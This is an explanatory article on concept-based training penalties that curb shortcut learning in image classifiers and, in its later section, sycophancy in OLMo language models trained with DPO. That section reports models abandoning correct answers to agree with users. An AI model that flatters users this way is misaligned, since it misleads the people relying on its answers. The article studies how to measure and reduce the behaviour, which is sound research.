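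Because the integral runs along a single coordinate, integrated gradients equals s(z) − s(z₀), the change in the score when the concept is deleted. Computing it requires two runs of the readout and no double backpropagation. Expected gradients simplifies in the same way. If the reference takes its coordinate from another training example, the attribution is the change in the score when that example's value replaces the original. Fel and colleagues call a penalty on this change "shuffle". Their "noise" penalty adds a random amount to the coordinate instead. Because only one coordinate changes, the credit can't go to another feature, but the altered activations may not correspond to any real image.

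### Shortcuts without a location

The gradient version is older. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) applied the penalty of Ross and colleagues to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They froze that layer and everything below it to keep the direction valid, and fine-tuned the rest for ten epochs.

They tested four shortcuts. In hand X-rays, they brightened images from one age group. In skin-lesion photographs, they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. They added a timestamp to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. The last shortcut was already in the data, a set of celebrity portraits in which people wearing collars are rarely blonde. The table shows the accuracy of VGG-16 networks.

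| Shortcut | Ordinary, shortcut present | Pixel penalty, shortcut present | Concept penalty, shortcut present | Concept penalty, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Hidden message | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% | 74.3% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 68.5% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 93.6% |

For brightness and the hidden message, the pixel mask has to cover the whole image, so the penalty can't penalize the shortcut separately from the hand or the lesion. It did not help with brightness.

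In the first three rows, Dreyer and colleagues added the shortcut to every test image, so the loss of accuracy measures reliance on it fairly directly. Brightening the X-rays lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 29 percentage points and the penalised network's by about 1. The hidden message lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 41 points and the penalised network's by 17, so much of the reliance on the message remained after the penalty.

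Across the four datasets and three types of network, the concept penalty always gave the highest accuracy when the shortcut was present, though it tied once. It sometimes lowered accuracy on clean images. For example, an EfficientNet's accuracy on the portraits fell from 96.6% to 92.0%. This is probably because the direction also contains some useful information, which the penalty suppresses.

A concept can be a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another. A timestamp shouldn't count as evidence for a tench, but similar digits help to recognise a digital clock. Penalising only the tench logit preserved accuracy on classes like the digital clock, whereas methods that edit the activations for all classes lowered it.

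To correct every class at once, Dreyer and colleagues give each logit a random plus or minus sign and penalise the derivative of the sum. In a plain sum, derivatives of opposite sign could cancel, but with random signs the squared derivative of the sum equals, on average, the sum of the individual logits' squared derivatives, as with random projections of the Jacobian.

The penalty's extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer, so it added only about 20% to the training time of VGG-16, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

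### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues extended the approach to other attributions, trainable encoders and language models. Their main vision experiment is the earlier one with land birds and waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in all 2,066 training pictures. It uses DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, with a small readout on top. They estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without using the class labels.

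Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, about the same as guessing. With a trainable encoder, penalising the final layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. With a frozen encoder, all seven penalties tested exceeded 94%. Penalising an earlier layer of a trainable network gave between 85.9%, for gradient times input, and 93.8%, for shuffle.

These results are strong evidence about reliance on the background, because every test bird appears on both backgrounds. However, the 64 paired birds make the task easier than most real ones. They show the same object with and without the shortcut, which the training set doesn't, and ordinary training didn't include them. Methods that delete the direction from the activations did about as well on the frozen encoder, so the penalty isn't the only way to use such pairs.

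### Which direction to penalise

On the frozen encoder, the choice of direction mattered far more than the choice of penalty. Fel and colleagues kept the gradient-times-input penalty and its strength fixed and changed only the direction v. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means, about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe (a linear classifier trained to detect the background), and 61% to 63% with a direction chosen only to predict the background by least squares.

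A direction that detects a concept better can make a worse penalty. Suppose one hidden unit's activation is patch + lighting and another's is lighting alone. The best detector of the patch subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). But adding a patch changes only the first unit, so the difference between the mean activations with and without the patch is (1, 0), provided the lighting is similar in both groups. A readout with weights (1, 1) has a derivative of zero along the detector's direction, so it incurs no penalty even though adding a patch raises its output by the full amount. A penalty along (1, 0) acts on the first weight, which determines how much the patch changes the output.

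Dreyer and colleagues had found the same problem with other data. They added each artificial shortcut to images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared this change with several estimates of v. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for an estimate based on correlations, which for yes-or-no labels points in the same direction as the difference of means. It was below 0.6 for support vector machines and other regression-based detectors. Networks corrected with the better-aligned direction were also more accurate. A developer who can paste the shortcut into a few images can run this check before training.

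The direction does not have to be exact. Fel and colleagues tried a family of directions v that balance how well v predicts the concept against how much the activations vary along it. The difference of means weights the two equally. Putting somewhat more weight on variance changed accuracy little, and accuracy with the nonlinear readout rose by about 1.5 points.

If the encoder keeps training, the representation can shift away from a fixed direction v, so developers have to re-estimate v from time to time. But Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, worries that doing this regularly could produce models whose concepts are harder to detect.

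### Not using a concept and not encoding it

A network can become independent of the background if the readout ignores the background or the encoder stops representing it. The form of the penalty influences which one happens.

For a linear readout with weight w on the concept's coordinate a, the gradient penalty is w², so only a smaller weight can reduce it. The penalty on gradient times input is (w·a)², which also falls if the encoder shrinks a. With w = 2 and a = 3, the penalties are 4 and 36. If the encoder then brings a to zero, the gradient penalty stays at 4, but the penalty on gradient times input falls to zero.

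Fel and colleagues observed both outcomes in the trainable DINOv2 network. After training with the gradient penalty on the final layer, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly. With the penalty on gradient times input, the activations for land and water merged within each class of bird, and even a newly trained nonlinear detector could no longer distinguish the backgrounds.

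They then varied how much of the penalty's derivative reached the encoder through a. For small amounts, the background stayed readable. Beyond a threshold, which was lower for larger λ, the background abruptly became much harder to read along the original direction. A developer who wants the network to keep the concept can therefore treat a as a constant in the backward pass, so that training lowers the penalty only by reducing the readout's sensitivity.

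It hardly matters whether a bird classifier still encodes the background, but erasing patches from the activations would harm a skin-lesion classifier that should also warn the doctor about them. However, if a concept remains in the activations, later training without a penalty could make the network rely on it again.

When the encoder can change, training can also lower the gradient form of the penalty without changing any prediction. For example, doubling all the activations and halving the readout's weights divides the penalty by four. Gradient times input stays the same, because the coordinate doubles while the derivative halves.

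### Conditional rules and chest drains

A concept inside the network can also determine when a penalty applies. Fel and colleagues used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used photographs of golf balls to train a readout of a frozen vision transformer to rely on the tee when one is visible and on the ball otherwise.

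In images with a tee, covering the tee lowered the readout's score by about 27%, and covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, covering the tee did not lower the score, and covering the ball lowered it by about 50%. A rule with a watermark in place of the tee gave similar results. The penalties therefore changed which parts of the image affected the score, without anyone having to draw training masks.

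The medical experiment concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The training set had 576 X-rays with both the disease and a drain and 576 with neither. The classifier was a linear readout on a frozen encoder pretrained on X-rays.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the training data were balanced across the four combinations of disease and drain. Penalising a direction estimated from drain labels closed most of this gap.

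Fel and colleagues also had a language model search for the shortcut. It looked at the X-rays that most strongly activated each of 120 sparse-autoencoder features and rated how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. They told it about the drains in one prompt but in another asked only for cues that are not evidence of the disease, and it then picked out electrode leads, burned-in text and image borders as well as tubes. Several penalties based on its choices did as well as or better than training on balanced data.

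These penalties used up to eight directions at once, which worked better than one. Drains differ in side, position and course, and there may be several shortcuts. A correction that is too narrow can lead a model to replace one shortcut with another. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives an example from models that classify images through human-readable concepts. After the removal of "bookcase", a sign of an indoor scene, plain retraining led a model to pick up "bedroom" instead.

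The worst-group accuracy of 56% on the X-rays is too low for medical use. A small lead over balanced training could also easily be due to chance, because each test group has only 25 patients. One patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points, and the standard error of that accuracy is about 10 points.

The search relied on drain labels. The language model didn't see them, but the 600 X-rays used to estimate its directions came from a pool the researchers had balanced by disease and drain. They also chose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation patients, which requires knowing who has a drain.

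### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy in a language model is excessive agreement with the user. Fel and colleagues measured it by asking the model factual multiple-choice questions, telling it its answers were wrong, and counting how often it changed them.

They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. In the pairs used for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, a large model had written the chosen replies and a small model had written the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs made OLMo 3 considerably more sycophantic.

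Yet hardly anything in the data looks sycophantic. A language model judge flagged less than 1% of the replies, and more of the flagged replies were rejected than chosen. Removing 30,000 pairs that scored highly on a sycophancy direction reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. One explanation is that the trained model picks up general differences between the two models that wrote the replies, since the large one is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. There would be no particular words for a mask to cover.

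The difference of means between replies that give in and replies that stand firm still gives a direction. Fel and colleagues tested three versions of this direction by adding each to the model's activations or subtracting it. The best version came from replies that expressed the stance in words, such as an apology for a mistake, rather than giving only the letter of the answer. It could move the share of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%.

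During DPO, the readout s was the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen reply over the rejected one. Penalising gradient times input kept sycophancy close to its pre-DPO level and preserved nearly all of DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with λ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is least precise for the largest model, because ordinary DPO raised its sycophancy less.

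Shuffle and noise failed here, although both had worked well on birds. They reduced sycophancy only about as much as a lower learning rate would, by making the model learn less from the preference data in general. Filtering the data, changing the rewards and adding special prompts during training did no better. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods depend on some visible sign of sycophancy in the examples, while gradient times input changes the direction of the weight updates. They have not tested this explanation separately. The finding that the direction matters more than the penalty seems to hold only for frozen representations.

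Penalizing gradient times input does not always erase a concept either. After DPO with this penalty, a newly fitted linear detector could still perfectly distinguish replies that gave in from those that stood firm.

Another test located the change in the weights. Copying five neighbouring layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model reproduced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy and hardly changed benchmark scores. Copying the layers leading up to the penalised layer worked best, while copying layers well above it had no such effect, so the correction seems to happen mainly in the encoder.

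The sycophancy test measures behaviour, but it covers only one kind of sycophancy. A model could also do well on it by ignoring every correction, including justified ones. A second test in which the user is right would reveal this.

### Alternatives and outside reactions

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds a direction from the weight changes that fine-tuning makes, so it doesn't need examples labelled for the concept. It then removes the spurious correlation from the weight updates but leaves the concept in the activations. This has the same aim as a penalty that stops the readout from using a concept but doesn't erase the concept.

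*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps the penalty on pixels but uses masks of meaningful concepts. It rewards a vision transformer for high attributions inside the masks and penalises attributions outside them. With these terms alone, the explanations matched the masks closely, but accuracy dropped severely. Preventing that drop required a further term that keeps the outputs close to the original model's predictions.

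There seem to be no independent tests of Fel and colleagues' results yet. Booth reports in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, November 2026) that the tested models are roughly 1/300 the size of frontier systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make directions easier to estimate. Booth quotes one outside researcher, Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who had commented on the manuscript before publication, as had Dreyer. Saphra says that the technique "could be a breakthrough" and that its practical value will depend partly on whether the improvements justify the work of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns. In the X-ray experiment, a language model did much of that work, but people still had to supply the balanced images.
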